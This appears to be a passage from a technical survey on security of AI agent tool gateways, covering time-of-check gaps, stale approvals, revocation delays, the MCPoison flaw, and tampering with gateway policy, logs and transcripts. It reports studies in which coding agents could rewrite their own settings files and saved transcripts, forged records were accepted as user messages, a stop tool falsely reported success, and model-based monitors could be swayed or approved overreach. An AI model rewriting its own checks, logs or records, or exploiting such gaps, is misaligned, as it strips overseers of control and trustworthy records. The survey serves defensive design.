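Even if the gateway and the server agree completely about a message, the world can change before the action takes effect. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give a definition for agents that operate web browsers. Let a be an action, s₁ the state of the page when the agent observes it, and s₂ the state when the action takes place. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that a refers to in state s. A vulnerability occurs when

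Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂)

The same definition applies to tool calls. If the action *a* is "email customer 88", Bind gives that customer's current address. Forwarding the exact bytes keeps *a* fixed, but Bind(*a*, *s*) still changes if the customer's address changes.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study devoted to these gaps in agents. Lilienthal and Hong started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo and removed the prompt-injection tasks and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They examined the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand. They counted a task as vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed that it had not changed. By that standard, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable, meaning that a change between the two calls could matter, whether or not anyone had carried out an attack.

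The pair tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model.

- Prompt rewriting changed the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- State integrity monitoring used GPT-4o to label risky pairs of tools from their descriptions, then stopped the agent when it was about to complete such a pair. It detected 25 percent of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's own sequences and 14 percent in the plans that the agent produced.
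- Tool fusing combined two risky calls into one operation, with no step for the model in between. In the Slack tasks, the average time between the calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, a difference of about three runs on 66 tasks. The 12 percent is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans found by hand. If the combined test counted vulnerabilities with the automatic monitor, the monitor's weak detection would explain the low figure, and the true share could be much higher both before and after.

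Fusing is the most promising of the three, but it works only for pairs in which the model can choose the second call's arguments without reading the first result. It also leaves a gap of 0.07 seconds, thousands of times longer than the gaps Watson exploited in GSWTK. The shorter gap probably helps against a customer who edits a ticket over the internet, who has much less control over timing than Watson had on a single machine, but a program running on the server would still have plenty of time.

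Few papers study this problem. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) places only two in this category, *Mind the Gap* and a study of ten browser agents. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to whole desktops, where the check is a model's reasoning about a screenshot and the use is the mouse click that follows.

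Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed cases and five real websites. The attacker controls a page the agent visits but doesn't need prompt injection or a browser flaw. Ordinary page behaviour can be enough. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can load over the link the agent has decided to click.

All ten agents failed on at least one of three kinds of change. When the layout changed, agents that clicked at screen coordinates hit the wrong element. Agents that selected elements through the page's structure often avoided this, because the action either followed its target or failed if the target was gone. But no design prevented failures when the data changed but the target stayed in place. In one case, the user asks for a ticket at $600 or less, the agent sees a price of $500, and the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks the same "buy"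 button. The third kind of change is expiry. If a one-time password expires while the model is choosing its next step, the agent may retry repeatedly, so the usual harm is an unfinished task.

Their defence records changes to the page while the model is planning. Just before the action, it checks the record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the gap from seconds to around a hundred milliseconds. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot close it completely, because browsers give outside software no standard way to freeze a page. A rotating advertisement could also cause repeated cancellations, and the defence cannot detect a new price on the seller's server that the page does not yet show.

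In these experiments, the stale check is the one the agent made when it read the page or the calendar. A gateway may not have the condition that matters, since the $600 limit appears in the user's request and not in a click. A gateway can also lengthen the gap between the check and the action. AEGIS, for instance, holds a high-risk call for up to five minutes while a person decides. The call's arguments stay the same in that time, but the ticket, price or file they refer to may change. The gateway should therefore evaluate its rules again with fresh data after the approval. Approvals that last beyond one call also raise the question of how long any decision should remain valid.

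Where a service supports it, a better remedy is to put the condition into the call. A purchase tool could take a maximum price. The gateway would check that this maximum is within the user's limit, and the seller would check the current price against it in the same step that takes the payment. The shop's refund service could require the version number of the ticket that the agent read, and refuse the refund if somebody had edited the ticket since. The gateway can require the call to include such a condition, but the service has to check it at the moment of payment.

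## Remembered approvals and stale permissions

A cached decision is an earlier authorization that software reuses for a later access without a fresh check. Complete mediation does not forbid this outright, but Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to examine such proposals sceptically. They also wrote that if authority changes, "such remembered results must be systematically updated." To do that, somebody has to know where every copy of the decision is and be able to update it.

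They also described a problem that updating alone does not solve. An owner may revoke a user's access to a file while the user is working with it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the file contains sensitive data, but withdrawing access immediately may severely disrupt the user's work.

### Open files and SELinux's cache

When a program opens a file on Unix, the kernel checks the file's permissions and returns a descriptor, the same kind of number that Ostia's helper passed to sandboxed programs. Later reads and writes use the descriptor, and the kernel does not check the file's permissions again. If the owner removes read permission, the program can keep reading until it closes the descriptor. Checking only once is fast, and the permission is narrow because a descriptor refers to one open file. But the permission does not expire, and a server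 may keep a file open for months.

SELinux, a set of additional access controls for Linux, handles change better. It gives every process and file a label, and its policy lists what processes with one label may do to objects with another. Computing a decision from the policy is fairly slow, so the kernel keeps recent decisions in an access vector cache. Each entry's key combines the process's label, the object's label and the object's class, such as file or socket. When an administrator loads a new policy, the kernel invalidates the cached decisions, so it checks the next access against the new policy.

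SELinux also repeats its check when a program reads or writes an open file, if the policy, the program's label or the file's label has changed since the program opened the file. It does not repeat the check when the program reads a file it has mapped into its memory, because those reads don't need a system call.

All of this works because the policy, the cache and the point of use are in one kernel. An agent's permissions may be spread across a settings file on a laptop, a gateway's session store and a token from a cloud service, and no single component can update all three.

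### What agent systems remember

Software reuses a decision by looking it up under a key, and the key determines which later requests the decision covers. If something changes but the key stays the same, the old decision still applies.

| Remembered decision | Typical key | Change that the key misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Always allow" for a command | The tool and a text pattern, such as any command that starts with "python" | The script now contains different code |
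| Permission for a session | The session's identifier | The user has moved on to another task |
| OAuth access token | The token, with its scope and expiry time | The user has left the company or withdrawn consent |
| Approved tool | The names of the server and the tool | The tool has a new description, new arguments or new code |
| Sub-agent's permissions | The parent's session or permission mode | The sub-agent has a narrower job than its parent |

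An "always allow" rule for a program that runs scripts is especially permissive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. A standing rule extends that approval to every later version of the script.

MCP's authorization rules build on the OAuth standard. After the user consents, an authorization server issues an access token, which the client presents with each request. Many services check only the token's signature, scope and expiry time, without contacting the authorization server, so they accept the token until it expires even if the user has withdrawn consent. A service can instead query the authorization server on every request, but then remembering the approval no longer saves it any work.

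In Microsoft's draft gateway specification, a session lasts an hour by default, but an operator can revoke it immediately because the gateway looks up each session in its own store. The draft also requires servers to cache a client's successful verification, for ten minutes by default, but describes no way to remove it sooner. An operator who stops trusting an agent may therefore have to revoke its session and also wait for the cached verification to expire.

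### The cost of a late revocation

Suppose an agent makes r calls a minute and a revocation takes d minutes to have any effect. In that time, the agent can make up to

N = r × d

calls on authority that somebody has withdrawn. At 30 calls a minute, a token valid for 60 minutes permits up to 1,800 calls if the revocation comes just after the issue of the token. A gateway that rechecked the authority every 5 minutes would permit up to 150. These are worst cases. If revocations come at random moments, the average delay is half as long, and the figures fall to 900 and 75.

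At the shop, each call could refund up to $50 on a different ticket, so the longer delay could cost $90,000 and the shorter one $7,500. Microsoft's default rate limit of 100 calls per agent in any five minutes would reduce the two worst cases from 1,800 and 150 calls to about 1,200 and 100. For other tools, the number of calls matters much less. An agent can send the customer list to a stranger in one email, so it makes little difference whether it could send 150 emails or 1,800.

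Revoking permission can also fail to stop work that an earlier call started. Li and colleagues tried to stop background tasks in three coding agents, five times in each. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the process. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them. An operator who withdraws permission to run a program may therefore have to find and end the running copy, much as a Unix administrator may have to end a process that holds an open file.

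### When nobody has revoked anything

A cached decision is stale if the authority behind it has changed, for example because the shop's manager has stopped the agent from issuing refunds. A cached decision can also be wrong when the authority is the same but the context has changed. Suppose the shop lets the support agent send email to any address for the rest of a session, and the agent then reads the injected instruction in ticket 4417. Nobody has revoked the permission, so there is no revocation to detect, and a recheck five minutes later would still allow the agent to send email.

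The decision is a function D(q, a, c) of the request q, the authority a and the context c. Saltzer and Schroeder's condition covers changes in a. A designer could guard against changes in c by adding the context to the cache's key, but if the context includes everything the agent has read, almost no two requests will share a key and the cache will almost never save a check. The practical compromise is to record only a few facts about the context. AWS's rule for the healthcare agent, for example, requires recording only whether the agent has opened a patient's chart.

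Checking every call is not enough to solve this, because the check may also lack the relevant context. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language-model classifier that replaces most of the user's approvals. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so hostile text in a result cannot influence it directly. But it also cannot detect whether a hostile web page prompted a call, so it has to evaluate the call by its effect and by what the user asked for.

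The classifier can also extend an old approval to cover something new. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it allowed 17 percent of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent, sometimes an earlier approval of a similar action. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this through the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The classifier's errors are harder to predict than those of an ordinary cache, which uses an exact key, because the classifier decides afresh each time how far an earlier approval extends.

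### MCPoison and pinned definitions

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a flaw in how it remembered approved MCP servers. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, called it MCPoison. A project can contain a configuration file that lists the servers Cursor should use and the commands that start them. According to MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), Cursor 1.2.4 and earlier let someone replace the command in a configuration that the user had already approved. Cursor then ran the new command without a warning or another prompt.

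In a shared repository, anyone with write access to the relevant branch could make the change. *CVE-2025-54136*, a summary by the researchers' company, Check Point, adds that the malicious code could run every time the user opened the project. The user had approved a harmless command, but the stored approval evidently did not depend on what the command was.

Cyber Security News reports that the researchers told Cursor about the flaw on 16 July 2025 and that version 1.3, released on 29 July, fixed it. Cursor now prompts the user for approval after any change to the configuration, even a single added space.

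A common way to get this behaviour is to pin the approved definition with a cryptographic hash. A hash function H, such as SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length. Any change to the text almost certainly changes the number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same SHA-256 value. The procedure has three steps:

1. When the user approves a definition d, the software stores H(d) with the approval.
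2. Before each use, it computes H(d′) for the current definition d′.
3. If the two values match, it reuses the approval. Otherwise, it asks again.

The protection depends on what d includes. If d includes only a tool's description, a server could add a new argument without triggering another prompt. Including the whole file means that even spacing changes trigger prompts, and users learn to click through them. Microsoft's draft keeps one hash for the tool's description and another for its schema, the formal list of its arguments. It hashes the schema in a canonical form, which should prevent prompts over formatting changes.

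The draft is less clear about what happens after a mismatch. The scanner must report a critical threat, but none of the required checks on a tool call compares hashes. Those checks are, in order, the deny list, the allow list, approval for sensitive tools and the rate limit. A gateway could perform them all, report that issue_refund had changed, and still forward calls to it because its name was on the allow list. A separate component in the draft classes new descriptions as informational, although a tool's description affects how the model uses it. To enforce the pin, the gateway would have to suspend the tool until somebody approved the new definition.

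Even an enforced pin covers only the text that the software hashed. The command in a configuration may stay the same while the code of the program it starts changes, so for a local server the operator should pin the program's files too. The operator usually can't do this for a remote server. The company that runs the refund service can change what issue_refund does without changing its description.

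### Sub-agents and resumed sessions

Coding agents can start sub-agents to handle part of a task. Li and colleagues tested what these sub-agents may do in each permission mode of the three products. In all 45 runs, five for each of the nine combinations of product and mode, a sub-agent wrote outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. The agreement across all nine combinations is unlikely to be due to chance.

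A sub-agent that inherits its parent's permissions gains none that the parent lacked, but it usually has a smaller job and needs fewer of them. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege would give each program only the privileges its job requires. A sub-agent that summarizes web pages, for example, does not need to write files. If it inherits all of its parent's permissions, an attacker who injects an instruction into one of those pages could try to use any of them.

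Delegation also obscures what the user asked for. Inside the sub-agent, the parent's instruction replaces the user's message, so a task the parent invented looks like one the user authorized. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when the parent delegates the task, while the difference is still visible, and can refuse the delegation. The classifier runs again when the sub-agent finishes and reviews all of its actions in case an injected instruction took effect. By then the sub-agent has already acted, and the classifier only adds a warning to the results.

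Resuming a saved session raises a similar question, because its permissions were set earlier. Li and colleagues expected from their analysis of the documentation that resuming would restore those permissions. In the tests, the conversation came back but the permission mode did not. This is a good default when the earlier mode was looser. A developer who used bypass mode on Monday for a harmless experiment does not get it back on Thursday without choosing it again. However, a session that began under strict checks could continue under looser ones if the current settings are looser.

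In Claude Code, a scheduled task also survived the resumption, although it did not run during the test. A scheduled task can therefore outlast the permission mode in which it was created. Li and colleagues recommend that an agent ask again about any scheduled task it restores and verify that the saved record was not forged.

### How carefully people approve

The case for remembering a decision is weak when fixed rules make it, because a local check such as AEGIS's takes only a few milliseconds. A classifier is slower and more expensive, so Anthropic lets Claude Code read files and edit those inside the project without a classifier check. The case is strongest when a person makes the decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who said that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

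People who see too many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier post gave 93 percent. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands.

An experiment in the same post is better evidence. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Both the tester and the classifier would have allowed 110 of the commands.

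Anthropic was arguing for its own product. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, so developers on real projects may be more careful. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, which stayed the same throughout. It could partly reflect differences between testers, if those who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked fastest.

Practitioners describe themselves as more attentive than that. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approve by default, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the last figure is probably too low because it is self-reported. Three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, which would be a sensible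 use of limited attention if they do it.

Code review shows a similar drift. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), the share of the Copilot agent's code changes that repeat reviewers approved rose by 9.1 percentage points over time. Among reviewers who dealt with several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Codex and Devin. The paper takes this as a sign that the reviewers changed, rather than the quality of one agent's code. But all three agents could have improved over the same period, and reviewing code is a different task from answering a permission prompt.

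Fatigue also leads users to replace single approvals with standing ones. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to allow certain shell commands. Many of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. 62 percent of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for the shell, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. When auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores the broadest rules so that the classifier can check the commands they would allow. The rules remain in the settings file and apply again when the user changes to another mode, perhaps months after writing them.

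*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. The reports cannot show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because users don't report sessions that go well. Users who turn it on may also still be paying attention. In usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

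### Leases, revocation events and grants for one task

A gateway can limit how long it relies on an old decision in several ways. It can run a new check on every call. It can issue a lease, a permission that lapses unless the gateway renews it. It can keep a permission until it receives a revocation message, or it can tie the permission to a single task. The table assumes 30 calls a minute and a gateway that fails closed.

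| Method | Possible calls after revocation | Effect of losing contact with the policy service |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh check on every call | None, except calls in progress | Every call stops at once |
| Five-minute lease | Up to 150 | Calls continue until the lease ends, then stop |
| Revocation event that arrives after two seconds | About 1 | The event may never arrive, so calls continue |
| Grant for one task | As many as the grant still allows | Calls continue until the grant ends |

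A fresh check is the obvious choice when the rules are fixed and the policy service is close by, since it takes little time and removes the problem of stale authority. Leases suit a gateway that has to keep working through short outages. Revocation events are the fastest of the cached methods, but if the network drops the message, the gateway keeps using the old permission. Combining leases with revocation events limits the damage, because the event usually takes effect within seconds and the lease ends the permission if the event gets lost.

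These measures help little when a person makes the decision, because a five-minute lease on a human approval would only produce more prompts. A grant that covers a whole task is more promising. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs in which the user approves a plan once instead of approving each step, and others that interrupt the user only when an action would cross a sandbox boundary. Anthropic's figures give some support to the first idea. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections may have been about the quality of the plan, but the users had at least read the plan before rejecting it.

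Asking users to write their own rules in advance has worked less well. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model. The rules may not have been the main problem, because participants set most of them to "ask", which sent the decision back to a prompt, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

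The shop could avoid much of this by having its software create the grants. When a staff member confirms that the kettle in ticket 4417 arrived broken, the gateway could authorize one refund of at most $40 on that ticket and one email to its author. If a grant allows n uses, the agent can make at most the smaller of r × d and n calls after a revocation, so even if revocation were slow, the agent could issue only one refund and send one email. The grant would also limit the damage from a change in context, because an injected instruction could not redirect either call to another customer.

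The gateway still needs a reliable way to tell when the task is over. The model's output is unreliable for this because an injected instruction could make the model treat a finished task as still open. An expiry time is simpler, but the gateway should check it against its own clock. When Li and colleagues had a tool return a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs.

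## Who can alter the gateway, its policy and its log

If a gateway takes the time from a tool, it may accept an expired grant even though its own code is correct. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof therefore has to cover more than the program. For a tool gateway, there are four things to protect:

- the code that makes the decision
- the policy that the code applies
- the other inputs it relies on, such as the user's identity, the history of earlier calls and the clock
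- the log of its decisions

The shop's $50 refund limit depends on the first three. A $5,000 refund could go through if someone changed the comparison in the code, raised the limit in the policy, or told the gateway that the request came from a manager with a higher limit. A false log entry would not let the refund through, but it could hide it from the shop.

Who can write to each of them depends mostly on where the gateway runs.

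| Where the gateway runs | Code | Policy | Inputs | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the harness | Other code in the harness, and any tool that can write to its files | Any tool that can write to the settings file | The harness supplies all of them | The harness, and any tool that can write to the log file |
| Separate process, same user | Any program with that user's rights | Any program with that user's rights | The harness supplies most of them | Any program with that user's rights |
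| Separate machine | That machine's administrators | The same administrators | The harness supplies the calls, but users can prove their identity directly | The same administrators |
| Kernel | Anyone who can replace or compromise the kernel | An administrator | The kernel can identify the calling program, but the agent supplies the arguments | The kernel, and an administrator once the log is on disk |

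Running the gateway in a separate process keeps its checks out of the harness's memory, so code in the harness can't simply replace them. But an unsandboxed shell running under the same account usually has the same rights to the gateway's files as the gateway itself. An easy remedy is to run the gateway under its own account and give the agent's account no write access to the gateway's files.

### Settings files and separate machines

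Li and colleagues tested whether Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI could write to their own project and user settings. In bypass mode, all three could do so in five out of five runs. Gemini CLI could also do so in the mode that permits edits. The researchers note that they showed only that the files were writable, not that the products adopted the changes.

The result is unsurprising for a session in bypass mode. It is still a concern because changes to a settings file outlast the session, and a developer who chose bypass mode for an afternoon did not necessarily agree to different rules the next week. Gemini CLI's result in the stricter mode is more worrying, since a user who permits edits probably means edits to source code.

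The same study graded existing defences against Anderson's three requirements. Rules in the system prompt failed all three. Hooks that intercept tool calls met the tamper-proofness requirement because they run outside the model. Injected text can't rewrite a hook by itself, but Claude Code registers hooks in its settings files, so this grade is too generous when the agent's tools can write to those files.

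Claude Code also reads a managed tier of rules, which an administrator controls. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) notes that replies to permission prompts can't change this tier. Rules that must hold even when a user answers prompts carelessly belong there, provided the agent's account has no administrator rights.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, moves the gateway's policy, keys and log to a machine for which the agent has no credentials. The agent can send calls to the gateway but cannot read or change its rules. Kodathala acknowledges that anyone who fully compromises that machine defeats the design. The company therefore still has to trust the machine's administrators, but no longer has to trust every program on a developer's laptop.

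Moving the gateway does not by itself protect its inputs. If the gateway relies on the harness to identify the active user, a faulty harness can report the wrong one. In aiAuthZ, the user's own software signs each message with a secret key. The signature covers the user, the session, the message's hash, the time and a number that the gateway accepts only once. Every tool call must refer to the latest verified message in its session.

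aiAuthZ blocked all nine cases taken from a published study of agent failures, while a policy that checked arguments without verifying the user blocked four. Kodathala ran the comparison and left out two of the study's cases as failures that authorization could not prevent, so it is weak evidence of how often verified identity would help in general. Verifying the user would not help with ticket 4417, where the active user is genuine and the injected instruction comes from the ticket, so the recipient rule has to stop that email.

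Ordinary programs cannot alter a gateway that runs in the kernel of the same machine. But Son's threat model excludes attacks on the kernel and a maliciously trained model loaded into the kernel. The second exclusion is necessary because one layer of Son's gateway uses a language model to judge calls, which makes that model part of the code to protect.

### The saved conversation

Some gateways and monitors rely on what the user said earlier. Coding agents keep this in a transcript, which the harness writes to disk and reloads when the user resumes the session.

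Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode. Gemini CLI blocked the change, but through a general filter on shell commands rather than any protection on the file. The researchers then added a forged record to saved sessions and resumed them. Each product loaded the record as a user message in all eight of its runs. As a control, they added a record in the wrong format, which each product ignored in all six of its runs. The products therefore checked the record's format but not its origin.

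This matters for any check that compares an action with the user's request, since the request may come from a file that the agent can write to. The study did not test whether a forged message changed a monitor's decision. Li and colleagues reported the behaviour to the vendors but do not consider it an exploit, because it requires write access to the user's files. That is a fair assessment of the threat from an outsider, but it is less reassuring when the check is on the agent itself, which often has that access to do its job.

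A harness could sign each user message when it arrives and verify the signature when the session resumes, as long as the agent's tools can't reach the key. A gateway on another machine could keep its own copy of the user's messages.

Messages between agents have a similar weakness. When a sub-agent finishes, the harness labels its report with the sender's name. Claude Code and Gemini CLI format the report so that text inside it can't be mistaken for a label. In Codex CLI, Li and colleagues could not distinguish a forged label from a real one, though they did not test whether the forgery affected the parent agent's behaviour.

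### When the monitor is a model

Fixed rules treat the agent's text as data, so a rule that limits refunds to 50 blocks a request for 5,000 however the agent words it. If the monitor is itself a language model, the agent's wording can influence its decisions, even when the monitor runs on a protected machine and the agent can't change its code or policy.

Li and colleagues tested two such monitors, Claude Code's auto mode and Codex CLI's reviewer. They first replaced the monitor's answer with five kinds of failure: a malformed reply, an empty one, a web error, a dropped connection and no reply for 100 seconds. Both monitors blocked the action in every case, after one to three minutes of retries. They therefore fail closed, unlike some components of Microsoft's draft gateway.

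Next, they gave the monitors harmless actions, with gpt-6.1-sol as the judging model. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30. Claude Code's monitor approved 14 of the 15 that reached it. It classed the other one, an action on a harmless test file, as irreversible destruction. It refused the action and told the agent it could try another tool.

The researchers did not test whether anyone could persuade a monitor to approve a harmful action. The score of 30 out of 30 on harmless actions doesn't show whether this is possible, because a monitor that approved everything would have scored the same. The argument that these monitors can be influenced rests on their inputs. Both receive the text of the proposed action, and Codex CLI's reviewer also receives tool output and the agent's justification. The verdict then goes into a file that the agent can write to.

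The storage problem is easy to fix, since the harness could keep the verdict where the agent's account can't reach it. The input problem is harder. Designers can withhold the justification and the tool output, and Anthropic does withhold tool results from its classifier, though this removes some context. But the monitor still needs a description of the action, and that description comes from the agent. It is safer to have fixed rules limit what the agent may do, and to let the monitor refuse calls within those limits but not allow calls outside them.

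### What a hash chain proves

Many gateways protect their logs with a hash chain, which uses the same kind of function that pins tool definitions. Suppose the shop's gateway writes three records:

1. r₁: read_ticket, ticket 4417, allowed
2. r₂: issue_refund, ticket 4417, $40, allowed
3. r₃: send_email, outside address, denied

With each record, it stores a hash of that record together with the hash before it:

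h₁ = H(r₁)

h₂ = H(r₂, h₁)

h₃ = H(r₃, h₂)

An auditor recomputes the three values and compares them with the stored ones.

| Problem | Does the chain reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes $40 to $30 in r₂ | Yes, r₂ no longer matches h₂ |
| Someone deletes r₂ | Yes, h₃ depends on the missing h₂ |
| Someone deletes r₃ | Only if another party kept a copy of h₃ |
| Someone changes r₂ and recomputes h₂ and h₃ | Only if another party kept a copy of h₃, or the hashes require a key that this person lacks |
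| A second refund bypassed the gateway | No, the gateway never wrote a record |
| r₂ gives $40, but the service paid $80 | No, the record is unchanged since the gateway wrote it |

The chain establishes that the records are the ones the gateway wrote, but not that every event has a record or that the records are accurate.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chain whose hashes require a secret key. The test applied five kinds of tampering to ten-entry logs, 100 times each, including changing a field, removing a middle entry and forging hashes. Verification caught all 500 attempts. This confirms that the software worked, but the chain's mathematics already implies that verification will catch these kinds of tampering by anyone without the key. The test did not cover removing the last entry or events that nobody recorded.

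Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the case in which the program that writes the log writes an inaccurate record. They added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and made its harness leave one of the model's replies out of the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs, which was correct because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

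Logs also omit events when nobody has interfered with them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar gap occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The gateway in Son's paper may also omit events. According to the text, it records every decision, but in the pseudocode, when it denies a request because the model is unavailable, it returns before the step that writes the record. If the real code does the same, those denials would be missing from a chain that still passes verification.

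Careful reading does not make up for this. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, the model that best told altered records from originals detected 49 percent of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the originals. Checking against a second log worked much better. The researchers' sandbox independently logged the traffic between harness and model, and in one set of runs, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 clean records. The researchers had fixed the comparison rules before those runs, which makes the result more convincing.

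Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, construct an example in which an agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The mail gateway's record proves that the agent's log doesn't cover everything sent from the account, but it would also have to identify the sending program to show who sent the fourth email.

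The payment records that the shop could use to find unlisted routes can also serve as this second log if each payment carries the identifier of the gateway's decision. The shop also needs to send the latest hash to another party at regular intervals. Kodathala notes that without this copy, nobody could detect that a privileged person had rewritten the whole log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's own control still requires trust in the operator. In Son's gateway, each reboot starts a new chain, so the hashes do not link one session to the next.

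Designers of such logs often acknowledge their limits. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), for example, lists completeness as a non-goal. Of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, 13 kept no tamper-evident record, and the other three had only an append-only log written by the agent's own runtime. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity centre has called for logging that resists tampering by the agent systems themselves, and these frameworks fall well short of that.

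### Policies that a model writes

A read-only policy file suits the shop's support agent better than it suits a general assistant. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) compares a general assistant with a phone app, whose developer knows what the app does and can list its permissions before anyone installs it. The assistant's permissions depend on a task that the user describes in ordinary language and may change halfway through. By then, the assistant may have read untrusted text.

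A policy based on the user's request alone would avoid that text, but the request often lacks the details the policy needs. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a task in which the agent must invite a person named in a message and add her to the channels listed there. The narrowest correct policy would name that person and those channels. The system may not know them until the agent has read the message, so the policy has to be shaped partly by the outside data it is supposed to protect against.

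Two designs let a model propose policies but not enact them alone. In *ActGov* (2026), the model revises the policy before deployment, using tool specifications and records of earlier tasks. A solver then checks the new policy against security conditions that people have fixed in advance, and the policy takes effect only if the solver finds no violation. This check adds no solver time to individual calls, but it covers only those conditions.

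Progent, the system from Shi and colleagues, requires approval for any update that would allow new calls. Its solver can't determine whether the task justifies the update, so it matters who approves it. The operator can have Progent refuse all such updates, send them to a person or approve them automatically. Automatic approval removes the protection, but if Progent refused every update, the assistant with Alice's to-do list could read the list but not carry it out.

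The approver should be someone with authority over the resource, and the approval has to reach the gateway by a route that the agent can't write to. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a company requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment. The agent's chat interface recorded a confirmation for one such email, but the separate server that issues approvals had no matching record. Zhao and colleagues count this as a violation because the policy required that server's approval for that recipient and attachment. An approval of a policy change should be just as specific and show exactly which new calls the change would allow.

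Approving a call is also a smaller power than changing the rules. Fei and colleagues argue that a system which does not record who wrote each rule should reject a change from someone trusted only to answer prompts if any currently denied call would no longer be denied.

The shop could divide the authority in two. Its manager sets an outer policy B, which only an administrator can change, and a model writes a narrower policy P for each task. Progent supports such permanent constraints. With A(P) again standing for the calls that P allows, the agent can make only the calls in

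A(P) ∩ A(B)

A support worker can approve a wider P when a task requires it, but the result can never go beyond B. With a $50 cap in B, neither the model nor a support worker can authorize a $5,000 refund through issue_refund. This limit protects less if the agent's tasks vary widely, because B has to be broad enough for all of them.

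## Whether a gateway can be small and simple enough to verify

Protecting a gateway from changes is worthwhile only if it works correctly. Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough that someone could show it does. Researchers now offer agent gateways with formal guarantees, but "verified" can refer to any of four claims, and one can be true while the others are false.

| Claim | How it could be false at the shop |
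|---|---|
| The policy expresses what its author meant | The manager wanted at most $50 per ticket, but the rule caps each call |
| The engine evaluates the policy correctly | The engine compares amounts as text, so it sorts 100 before 50 and allows a $100 refund |
| Every call reaches the engine | A native shell requests a refund directly |
| The effect matches the call | The service pays the approved $40 for each of two kettles |

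The usual standard for verified software is seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that a real kernel can meet Anderson's requirement.

### What 3,000 error-free tests can show

Most software has tests instead of a proof. Suppose a gateway decides 3,000 test calls without an error. If its true error rate is p and the errors are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The upper bound at 95 percent confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

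(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

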